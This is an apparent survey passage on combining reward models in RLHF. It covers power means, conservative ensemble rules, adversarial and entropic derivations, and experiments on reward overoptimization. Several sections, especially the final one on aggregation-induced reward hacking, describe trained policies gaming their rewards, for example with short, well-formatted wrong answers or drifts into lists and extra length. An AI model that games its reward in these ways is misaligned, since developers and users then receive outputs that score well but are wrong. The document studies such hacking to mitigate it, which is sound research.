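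The median also limits the influence of honest people with strong preferences. If three annotators value a feature at 9 and seven value it at −1, the average is 2 but the median is −1, so the policy avoids the feature. The guarantee about welfare relies on the median being close to the average, which it isn't here. The median is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wanted a low exponent to protect a minority.

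A less drastic reply is that small lies have limited effects. Cousins points out that if people lie only when they would gain more than some fixed amount, the continuity of power means can limit the damage under certain conditions. This is reassuring about annotators who distort their answers slightly, but much less so about an organized group that exaggerates a lot.

### How the groups are drawn

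Most of these methods apply the welfare function to groups, so the result can depend on how the developer divides people. Suppose one policy gives four people utilities of (9, 9, 3, 3) and another gives each of them 5. If the groups are the first two people and the last two, the first policy's group averages are 9 and 3, so the second policy has the higher minimum. If each group instead contains one person with 9 and one with 3, both averages are 6, and the first policy has the higher minimum. The first policy has the higher average over all four people under either division.

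Weights raise a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues give every party the same weight and take the list of parties as given. If a party splits into two with identical preferences, the two together get more weight than the original party had. Weights proportional to the number of people avoid this, since dividing a group into identical parts leaves every power mean unchanged. But proportional weights give a small minority little influence, except at very low exponents.

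One reply is to group people by their preferences instead of their age or region, as MaxMin-RLHF does. People with similar preferences are less likely to have very different utilities for the same policy, so a group's average hides less variation among its members. The developer still has to choose the number of groups, and two may be too few to separate a small minority from the people most like it. More groups would help, but each would have fewer comparisons from which to learn its reward.

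## Conservative rules for combining an ensemble of reward models

The reason to give an ensemble's low scores extra weight is that training favours responses the models overrate.

### Five rules in use

Let r_1, …, r_k be k reward models' scores for one response, μ their average and s² = (1/k) Σ (r_i − μ)² their variance. Coste and colleagues compare the average, the minimum and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also try the median and the average minus one standard deviation. The last column of the table shows the result of each rule for a suspicious response that eight of ten models score 2 and two score −2.

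| Rule | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle score | 2 |
| Mean | μ | 1.2 |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimization | μ − λs² | −0.08 (λ = 0.5) |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − s | −0.4 |
| Worst-case optimization | the lowest score | −2 |

The average works well if the models' errors are independent and centred on zero, because they then partly cancel. With five models, the variance of the error falls to a fifth of a single model's. But if one of the five overrates a response by 10 points, the average rises by 2, and training can exploit that. Coste and colleagues therefore don't count the average as a conservative rule.

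The median can withstand errors of any size as long as most of the models are about right. In the example, it ignores the two models that disagree with the rest, which is a mistake if all the others overrate the response.

Taking the minimum score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it, and that can be a different model for each response. If this holds for every response, the policy's average minimum score is a lower bound on its true average quality. But the bound can be very loose, and one poor model that gives low scores at random can determine the ranking.

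Both penalties for spread rely on models disagreeing more about the responses they overrate. If our uncertainty about a response's quality is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the quality exceeds μ − s with probability 84%. The variance penalty depends on the unit of the scores. Doubling every score doubles μ and s but quadruples s², so we have to halve λ.

All of these rules except the average require the models' free constants to be fixed first. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres each model's rewards across responses to the same prompt before taking the minimum. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error shared by all the models cannot be detected from their scores alone, so none of the rules can correct it.

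### An adversary who pays to change beliefs

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that connects most of these. Let w_i be our probability that model i has the right score, which is 1/k if we trust all the models equally. An imaginary adversary replaces these probabilities with others, q_i, to make the response look as bad as possible, and pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The reward is what remains after the adversary has made the best choice:

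R = min over q of [Σ q_i r_i + β Σ q_i log(q_i / w_i)].

To find the minimum, define

Z = Σ w_i exp(−r_i/β) and q*_i = w_i exp(−r_i/β) / Z.

The second definition gives r_i = −β log(Z q*_i / w_i). If we substitute this into the expression in square brackets, the w_i cancel and leave

−β log Z + β Σ q_i log(q_i / q*_i).

The sum is the KL divergence between q and q*. It is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so the adversary chooses q* and

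R = −β log Σ w_i exp(−r_i/β).

This is the exponential mean with α = −1/β, which risk theorists call the entropic risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the amount of money that someone with an exponential utility function values as much as a gamble.

In the example, with β = 1, the adversary raises the combined probability of the two dissenting models from 20% to 93%. This lowers the expected score from 1.2 to −1.73, but the penalty for changing the beliefs adds back 1.27, so the reward is −0.46.

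### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

If β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities much, so R is close to the average. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, so R approaches the minimum. If m of the k models share the lowest score, moving all the probability to them adds a penalty of β log(k/m), so R is at most β log(k/m) above the minimum. In the example, this upper bound is −2 + 0.25 × log 5 ≈ −1.60 at β = 0.25, and R equals it to two decimal places.

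The variance penalty appears when our beliefs about the reward follow a normal distribution. Multiplying a normal density by exp(−r/β) moves it down without changing its width, so the adversary only has to choose how far to move it. Moving it down by δ lowers the expected score by δ and costs βδ²/(2s²). The best choice is δ = s²/β, for which the cost is half of the reduction, and therefore

R = μ − s²/(2β).

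This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β). An ensemble's scores are not normally distributed, so the formula is only an approximation. The table compares it with the exact value for the eight-and-two example.

| β | Exact reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 1 the variance rule is not cautious enough, because it doesn't account for the outliers all being on the low side. Below β = 0.4 it gives a reward below −2, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution of belief over the ensemble's scores could justify such a reward. Adding the next term of the series, which accounts for lopsidedness, corrects the value at β = 4 but makes it worse at β = 1, where it gives −1.10.

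The variance rule also violates monotonicity. Its derivative with respect to one model's score r_i is (1/k) × [1 − (r_i − μ)/β], which is negative when that score is more than β above the average. At β = 0.25, raising the score from any of the eight favourable models would therefore lower the reward. A response that eight models score 0.4 and two score 4.4 has the same average and variance as the original example. Although every model scores this response at least 0.4, at β = 1 the variance rule again gives −0.08, while the exact rule gives 0.62.

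### The link to power means

For scores that are close together, a power mean is approximately μ − (1 − p)s²/(2μ). This matches the adversary's μ − s²/(2β) when

β = μ/(1 − p).

A power mean therefore behaves like an adversary whose penalty, β, rises with the average score, so the same spread lowers the combined score less for a good response than for a poor one. For the earlier list (8, 8, 8, 3), the geometric mean corresponds to β = 6.75. The approximation gives 6.40 for both rules, and the exact values are 6.26 for the geometric mean and 6.36 for the adversary's rule.

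There is also an exact link, which involves the policy's probabilities. Training with a KL penalty of strength τ multiplies a response's probability by exp(R/τ), before rescaling. If model i were the only reward model, the factor would be exp(r_i/τ). Substituting the formula for R gives

exp(R/τ) = M_p(exp(r_1/τ), …, exp(r_k/τ)), with p = −τ/β.

Training on the average reward thus uses the geometric mean of the models' factors, and an adversary with β = τ uses their harmonic mean. In the example with τ = 1, eight models would each multiply the response's probability by 7.4 and the other two would each multiply it by 0.14. The geometric mean is 3.3, so the average reward makes the response more likely, but the harmonic mean is 0.63, so the adversary makes it less likely.

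Hahami and colleagues propose β = τ as a default, which would remove the need to tune λ. They tie the two for simplicity but allow other ratios, since τ limits changes to the policy and β limits changes to our beliefs. The default can make λ extreme. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in their reinforcement learning experiments, for which the default gives λ = 50. In their best-of-n experiments, the λ that worked best was 0.5.

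### Whether an adversary is the right assumption

The derivation assumes an adversary without justifying that assumption. Hahami and colleagues also start from a Bayesian model in which a higher reward makes a response more likely to count as optimal. This leads to +β log Σ w_i exp(r_i/β), which rewards uncertainty. In the example, it gives 1.78 at β = 1, well above the average of 1.2. Someone who trusts the probabilities w_i and only wants the highest expected quality would use the average.

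The argument for caution must be that these probabilities are too favourable to the responses that training selects. If so, we can correct for this directly with the first section's formula for a response's expected quality given its score. Suppose quality averages 0 with a variance of 1, and a response scores 3. Its expected quality is 2.4 if the error variance is 0.25, and 1.5 if the error variance is 1. The more uncertain response loses more, as it would under a conservative rule. But the correction pulls uncertain scores towards the average, so it raises a score of −3 with an error variance of 1 to −1.5, whereas a variance penalty lowers all uncertain scores.

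Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, reach a similar rule by minimizing the chance that training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. Suppose training changes the probability of each response y by a small amount d_y, and the score r_y has an independent error with variance σ_y². The expected improvement is largest relative to its standard deviation when d_y is proportional to

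(r_y − c) / σ_y²,

where c is an average of the scores for that prompt, weighted by 1/σ_y². Uncertain scores then have less influence in either direction. In a simulation with 100 possible responses and randomly drawn variances, training on the raw scores left the policy worse than the starting one 19% of the time. Dividing by the variance reduced this to 7%, while subtracting the variance (λ = 1) raised it to 33%. The proof assumes normal errors and small changes to the policy, so it doesn't cover a long training run.

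### When caution changes the choice

A conservative rule can change which response wins only if the models disagree more about some responses than about others. Suppose five models' scores for each response are independent draws from a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ for every response. The lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16σ below the mean, so taking the minimum lowers every response's expected score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking by expected score.

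Under these conditions, taking the minimum only adds noise, because the minimum varies more across sets of models than the average does. If one response is truly better by σ, the average of five scores ranks the worse response higher about 6% of the time, and the minimum does so about 14% of the time.

Now suppose response A has a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while response B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected minimum of five scores is 0.67 for A and 1.42 for B, so B ranks higher. A variance penalty has the same effect if λ is above 0.27. In general, it reverses a ranking when λ times the difference in variance exceeds the difference in mean score.

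The comparison has to be between responses to the same prompt. If the models disagree equally about every response to a difficult prompt, the penalty is the same for all of them and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models identically but independently and measured both kinds of disagreement among them. For pairs of responses from the RewardBench test set, they calculated how much the models varied in the preferred response's score and in the gap between that score and the rejected response's. The scores ran from 1 to 20.

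| Type of prompt | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The reward models disagree mostly about the general level of the scores, not about which response is better. Their scores for a single response typically have a standard deviation of about 2, but for a typical reasoning pair, one response's lead over the other has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The standard deviations for two responses can't differ by more than the standard deviation of the lead, so subtracting one standard deviation from each average would change the lead by at most about 0.1 points. For chat the limit is about 1.2 points, which gives a conservative rule more opportunity to change the choice.

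### What caution costs

Reward models' scores tend to differ on responses unlike their training data, and some of these responses are good. Suppose five models give an unusual response scores of 9, 9, 8, 5 and 4, and all give a familiar one 6. The average ranks the unusual response higher, 7 to 6. The minimum ranks the familiar one higher, and so does the variance rule with λ = 0.5, which gives the unusual response 4.8. If the true quality of the unusual response is 7 and that of the familiar one is 6, both conservative rules select a response that is one point worse.

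During training, a conservative rule can keep the policy close to the kinds of response that annotators have already seen. The KL penalty doesn't always do this. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the KL penalty's contribution for a single sampled response, log(π/π_ref), is negative when the new policy is less likely than the reference policy to give that response. The penalty then becomes a bonus, even if the response is bad and the reward model overrates it.

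Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic and can prevent training from finding a good policy. Their adversary must choose one plausible reward function for the whole policy rather than a different one for each response, which they prove is less conservative. However, when the minimum is taken after averaging over responses, a policy may be able to exploit different models' errors on different responses, as in the earlier example of an even mixture of two overrated responses.

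A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the spread. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from k models is about √(2/(k − 1)), or 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. When best-of-n compares many responses, a variance penalty will favour some of them just because the five models happened to agree.

A small ensemble may also contain no model that gives the suspicious response a low score. If a fifth of all the reward models we could have trained would give it −2, the chance that none of five randomly chosen models does so is 0.8^5, or 33%. With ten models the chance is 11%. If none of the models in the ensemble gives the response −2, every rule gives it a reward of 2.

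Coste and colleagues list having no parameter to tune as an advantage of the minimum, but the size of the ensemble acts much like one. For normally distributed scores, the expected minimum is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, so adding models makes the rule more conservative. With the variance penalty or the adversary's formula, adding models mainly improves the estimate.

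Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default because small ensembles give little information about the shape of the distribution. That is reasonable when β is large compared with the spread of the scores. When β is small, the exact formula seems safer because its result always stays between the lowest score and the average.

### Cheaper sources of uncertainty

An ordinary ensemble requires developers to train several large models, keep them all in memory and run each one on every response. Developers can avoid most of this computation and memory use by sharing the main network and giving each member only its own output layer. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) calls this design a linear-layer ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports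 that a shared network performs about as well as a full ensemble while using much less memory and training time.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows more variation between members. It freezes a layer's original weights W and learns a small correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. B and A are narrow matrices, often with less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. Zhai and colleagues found that the members of a plain LoRA ensemble were too similar to give useful estimates of uncertainty. They therefore stack the members' A matrices during training and reward a high nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which encourages the members to learn different corrections. Each response still has to go through every member, which slows down reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues note.

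Weight averaging removes the need to run several reward models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights to make one model. This is possible because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually still work when their weights are averaged. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several expert subnetworks inside one reward model and then merges them in a similar way. Both methods produce only one score, so a conservative rule can't use disagreement between scores.

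It is also possible to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a vector e, which represents the prompt and response, by a set of learned weights. Zhang and colleagues measure how well the training data determined those weights in the direction of e:

U(x, y) = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = cI + Σ e_j e_jᵀ.

The sum runs over the responses in the training data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small positive constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the overall scale. If c = 1 and the training data consists of 99 responses that all have the vector (1, 0), another response with that vector has an uncertainty of b/√100, or 0.1b. A response with the vector (0, 1), a direction that never occurred in training, has an uncertainty of b. Calculating U takes little compute because M⁻¹ can be computed in advance, but U doesn't account for errors in the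 vectors. If the network represents a bad response in the same way as a good one, U will be low for both.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of these lower-compute approaches: ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian version of the last-layer method, and dropout, which measures how much the score changes when random parts of the network are switched off. Its metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the main network frozen did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison used fixed pairs of responses, so it doesn't test how reliable the estimates remain once a policy starts to exploit them.

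## Experiments on ensembles and overoptimization

Testing how a combination rule holds up in training requires optimizing a policy against the combined score and measuring its quality in some other way. Most such experiments compare a single reward model with ensembles that use the average, the minimum, and one or two penalties for spread. The ensembles beat the single model, but results differ on whether the minimum beats the average.

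### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues, whose gold-score design made such experiments affordable, also found formulas for how the gold score changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and count gold scores from zero at the start. For best-of-n, the gold score follows

R(d) = d (a − b d),

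and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d (a − b log d).

The positive numbers a and b depend on the proxy reward model and the optimization method. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and loses all of that gain when d reaches twice that value. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and loses its gain when d is e ≈ 2.7 times as large. An ensemble can help by raising a or lowering b. For example, halving b would double both the distance at which best-of-n peaks and the gain at the peak.

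Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then successfully used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons no proxy did much better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed, expected quality would never fall as the proxy score rose. It did fall after the peak, so at least some of the errors must not fit those assumptions.

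Two of Gao and colleagues' findings about KL divergence affect how we should read later experiments. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for a similar improvement, so equal KL distances don't mean equal amounts of optimization between the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and never improved the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this second finding may depend on their training settings.

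### Five reward models and a synthetic truth

Coste and colleagues applied this design to ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers ran the experiments once with these labels and once with a random quarter of them flipped.

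In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Averaging the models' scores was the only one of the three ensemble rules that led to overoptimization, and only with label noise. The noiseless result is weak evidence that averaging is safe, because Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce overoptimization in best-of-n without noise.

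Even with noise, the choice of rule hardly affected the final results of best-of-n. Judged by the gold model, the final responses beat those chosen with single reward models 57.8% of the time for the average, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Most of the benefit therefore came from using five models instead of one.

The rules differed more in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Under label noise, the average gave its best final result with a KL penalty of 0.1, ten times what the two conservative rules needed.

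Caution helped in reinforcement learning with both smaller and larger reward models. The table gives win rates against policies optimized with single reward models, all with 25% label noise.

| Reward model size | Optimization | Average | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
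| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed during training. With label noise, the variance of the models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. They take this as a hint that the average lets the policy exploit whichever model overrates a response. That may be right, but penalizing variance would limit it even if disagreement were unrelated to quality.

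Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth model added little. The ensembles did not collapse when training was extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict whether it would overoptimize, and the model with the highest loss did not. A developer therefore can't find the most robust of five reward models by testing them on held-out data.

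The failures of single reward models were easy to recognize. When asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the cloud was the future of technology until its answer reached the length limit. The policies trained with ensembles gave shorter answers, although some were repetitive too.

### Twenty-five reward models and human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that changing only the fine-tuning seed leaves reward models too similar. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for every task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They built pretraining ensembles by combining five models from different pretraining runs, and fine-tuning ensembles by combining five models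 from the same pretraining run.

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences. Those for the news task learned to predict whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. The largest ones got 71.4% of the Reddit comparisons right, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more about summaries selected by optimization. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice at 2.88 on average, against 0.67 for a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored the choice at 2.63, and models from other runs at 2.35. About a tenth of the apparent gain disappeared when a model with the same pretraining scored the choice,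 and about a quarter when a model with different pretraining did.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality by how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy. The table gives these win rates for the pretraining ensembles, where the selected response was the best of 64 for summaries and the best of 32 for conversations.

| Rule | Reddit summaries, 220 million | Reddit summaries, 3 billion | Conversations, 3 billion |
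|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The differences between rules are small. Eisenstein and colleagues judge the minimum worse overall, although it did slightly better than the average for summaries with the smallest models. They suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that case.

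For summaries, how the researchers built the ensemble mattered at least as much as how they combined its rewards. The average over a fine-tuning ensemble of the largest models won 87.3% of the time, less often than the minimum over a pretraining ensemble. But in conversations, the average over a fine-tuning ensemble won 80.5% of the time and did better than every other method except the average over a pretraining ensemble.

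The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it may share their errors. As a check, the researchers asked PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on this data, which response was better. It also preferred the ensembles to single models. The advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ensembles was clear for summaries but not statistically significant for conversations.

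In reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. The next table shows the average score the evaluator gave to conversations when the smallest reward models guided training. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further from where it started.

| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
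| Fine-tuning ensemble, average | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, average minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, average | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, average minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

At the weakest penalty, subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tuning ensemble a little but hurt the pretraining ensemble a lot. This may be partly chance, but it does not support the idea that a more cautious rule is always safer. With the largest reward models, the pretraining ensemble's score was still rising at a KL penalty of 0.01, while the single model's score had begun to fall. Measured overoptimization was greater with PaLM 2 as the evaluator than with T5, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences makes policies look better than they are.

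### Five habits the ensembles did not prevent

A policy can have specific faults despite a good average score, so Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies had drifted from the preference data. They found five that appeared even when the policies were trained on the average of a pretraining ensemble.

In conversations, the policy began to answer with lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After training, they made up about 50% of the policy's answers for the ensemble and for three of its five members. The shares in the preference data don't suggest that annotators liked lists, so the reward models seem to have learned indirectly to score them highly.

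For Reddit posts, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences. For news articles, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out most of the details is less likely to contradict the article, and every member of the ensemble rewarded leaving them out.

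These policies were trained on the ensemble's average reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the minimum would have worked. The minimum might have done better with lists, because two of the members favored them less strongly. It helps much less when every member rewards the same fault.

### Why the studies disagree about the minimum

The two studies disagree only slightly about best-of-n, where both found that the minimum and the average ended up within two or three percentage points of each other. The strongest evidence for the minimum comes from reinforcement learning, where Eisenstein and colleagues report no results for that rule.

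The studies also define quality differently. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model's score defines quality. If it scores long answers higher, then long answers count as better, and a reward model that learns to favor them has made no error. The remaining errors come from small reward models imitating the larger gold model imperfectly, and from the labels that the researchers flipped. Human annotators have biases too, which every reward model trained on their labels can inherit. PaLM 2 had not been trained on those labels, so its evaluations were better able to reveal these biases.

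Label noise probably matters most. A random flip doesn't depend on the content of a response, and different models may learn different things from it. Ramé and colleagues argue that reward models memorize wrong labels differently in different training runs, and that averaging their predictions preserves what they memorized. If so, random flips create errors on which the models disagree, and this disagreement affects the minimum and the variance penalty but not the average. An annotator's bias toward longer summaries, by contrast, creates an error that the models share. Flipping a quarter of the labels adds a realistic amount of noise, but choosing them at random may have favored the conservative rules.

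Model size could explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues got their main results with reward models of 44 million parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum competitive only at their smallest model size. But the variance penalty kept its advantage in reinforcement learning when Coste and colleagues used reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation.

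The studies also optimized by very different amounts. Choosing the best of 12,500 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8.4, compared with 3.2 for the best of 64 and 2.5 for the best of 32. If overoptimization has barely begun at n = 64, a rule designed to prevent it can help only a little, and the extra noise in the minimum will make its results worse.

In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues followed one training run and recorded the gold score and KL divergence throughout. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. They point out that a policy in the middle of a run may not be the best available at its KL divergence from the initial policy. A rule that only slows learning could then appear to prevent overoptimization. The 10,000-step runs reduce this worry for the ensembles, but they cover only one setting of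 the KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed each reward model's free constant before comparing scores, which should have favoured their minimum over that of Coste and colleagues, who describe training with the ordinary loss, which leaves the constants free. If those constants had differed a lot, Coste and colleagues' minimum would have done no better than a single model. It did much better, so the constants were presumably similar.

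Hahami and colleagues attribute the minimum's weak results to its discarding every score but the lowest. They also take the variance penalty's success as a sign that the scores in real ensembles are fairly symmetric, with a single peak. This inference is weak, because a penalty could succeed for other reasons, including a lucky choice of λ. Afrin and Shihab conclude more modestly from Coste and colleagues' results that the average is not the one correct way to combine an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest the same about the minimum.

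### Merging the reward models

Ramé and colleagues average the weights of several reward models instead of combining their scores. The models differ in the order of their training data, in settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes in which checkpoint of the starting model they were trained from. Averaging the weights should help by keeping what all the runs learned in common and diluting what each run memorized separately, including wrong labels.

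On a summarization task, a policy trained on the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model. Quality still collapsed eventually, but merging more models, up to ten, raised peak quality and delayed the collapse, much as a smaller b would in the curves above.

Fu and Xue compared their merged reward model with the main alternatives. To build it, they copied the internal layers of a single model into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router decides which of the other seven to use for each token. After training, they merged the experts into an ordinary model. The alternatives were ensembles of four models, combined by the average, the minimum or the variance penalty, and a weight average of three models. All the reward models had 1.1 billion parameters, a 13-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores, and the KL penalty was 0.01.

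Versions that used four or six of the routed experts during training generally reached higher gold scores than any competing method. The version with two experts also did well, though the average of the ordinary ensemble overtook it at times during training. Gold scores still fell after their peak. With six experts, merging seemed to bring back some overoptimization, since the merged model peaked higher and then declined while the unmerged one generally kept improving.

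The reward models in this comparison were weak. In a separate test on human judgements of helpfulness, the single model picked the preferred response 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The three ensemble rules all scored about 55%, and the best merged model scored 57.6%. With models this inaccurate, the ranking of methods may not carry over to the reward models that developers use.

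Merging reward models offers little protection against bias in the preference data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a policy trained on a weight-averaged reward model became more biased during training, and did so faster than policies trained on two other reward models designed for robustness.

### Larger models and mixed families

Reward models have grown since these experiments, but they still sometimes prefer flawed responses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one sound and the other with a specific flaw, such as made-up authority or missing caveats. The models preferred the sound response between 68% and 84% of the time on average. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 80%, below one model with 3 billion parameters and another with 8 billion.

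The models also had different weaknesses. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the sound response only 21% of the time, while the largest model did so 77% of the time. On one kind of unsupported authority, scores ranged from 34% to 98%. This is a reason to build ensembles from different model families, since one member may penalize a flaw that another rewards. However, the benchmark tested the models one at a time and did not train a policy against any combination of them.

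*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to solve mathematical problems using rewards from a mixed ensemble of four evaluators. Each evaluator gave its probability of answering "yes" to a question about the solution. One evaluator was the policy itself, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

The reward was the average of the logarithms of the four probabilities, so it ranked solutions by the geometric mean of those probabilities (p = 0). The geometric mean gives a dissenting evaluator more influence than an ordinary average would.

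The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions with known answers, so the experiment didn't need a gold model. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator, though the combined reward rose more smoothly. Neither the variety of evaluators nor the lower exponent prevented overoptimization. We can't tell from this experiment whether a still lower exponent would have done better.

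### Hacking caused by the combination rule

In all these experiments, the problems begin with errors in the reward models. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that can occur even when every score is accurate. They trained language models on mathematical problems, using the unweighted sum of three rewards between 0 and 1 for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length.

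A short, neatly formatted wrong answer scores 0 for correctness and 1 each for format and length, for a total of 2. A correct answer that breaks the format and length rules scores only 1. Format and length are also easier to learn than mathematics. Between steps 35 and 40 of one training run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Short wrong answers then made up most of the policy's output, which left it few correct answers to learn from.

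Their remedy still sums the rewards but changes the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its recent average is lower than the others', if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| | Correctness | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
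| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics, but it raised the average of the three scores from 46.0 to 75.4, as maximizing their sum should. Calling this reward hacking assumes that correctness matters more than format and length, or that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. A developer who thinks so could also have given correctness a larger weight from the start. Fixed weights don't always reduce correctness, either. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they raised it from 8.5 to 15.9, and changing weights raised it to 18.6.

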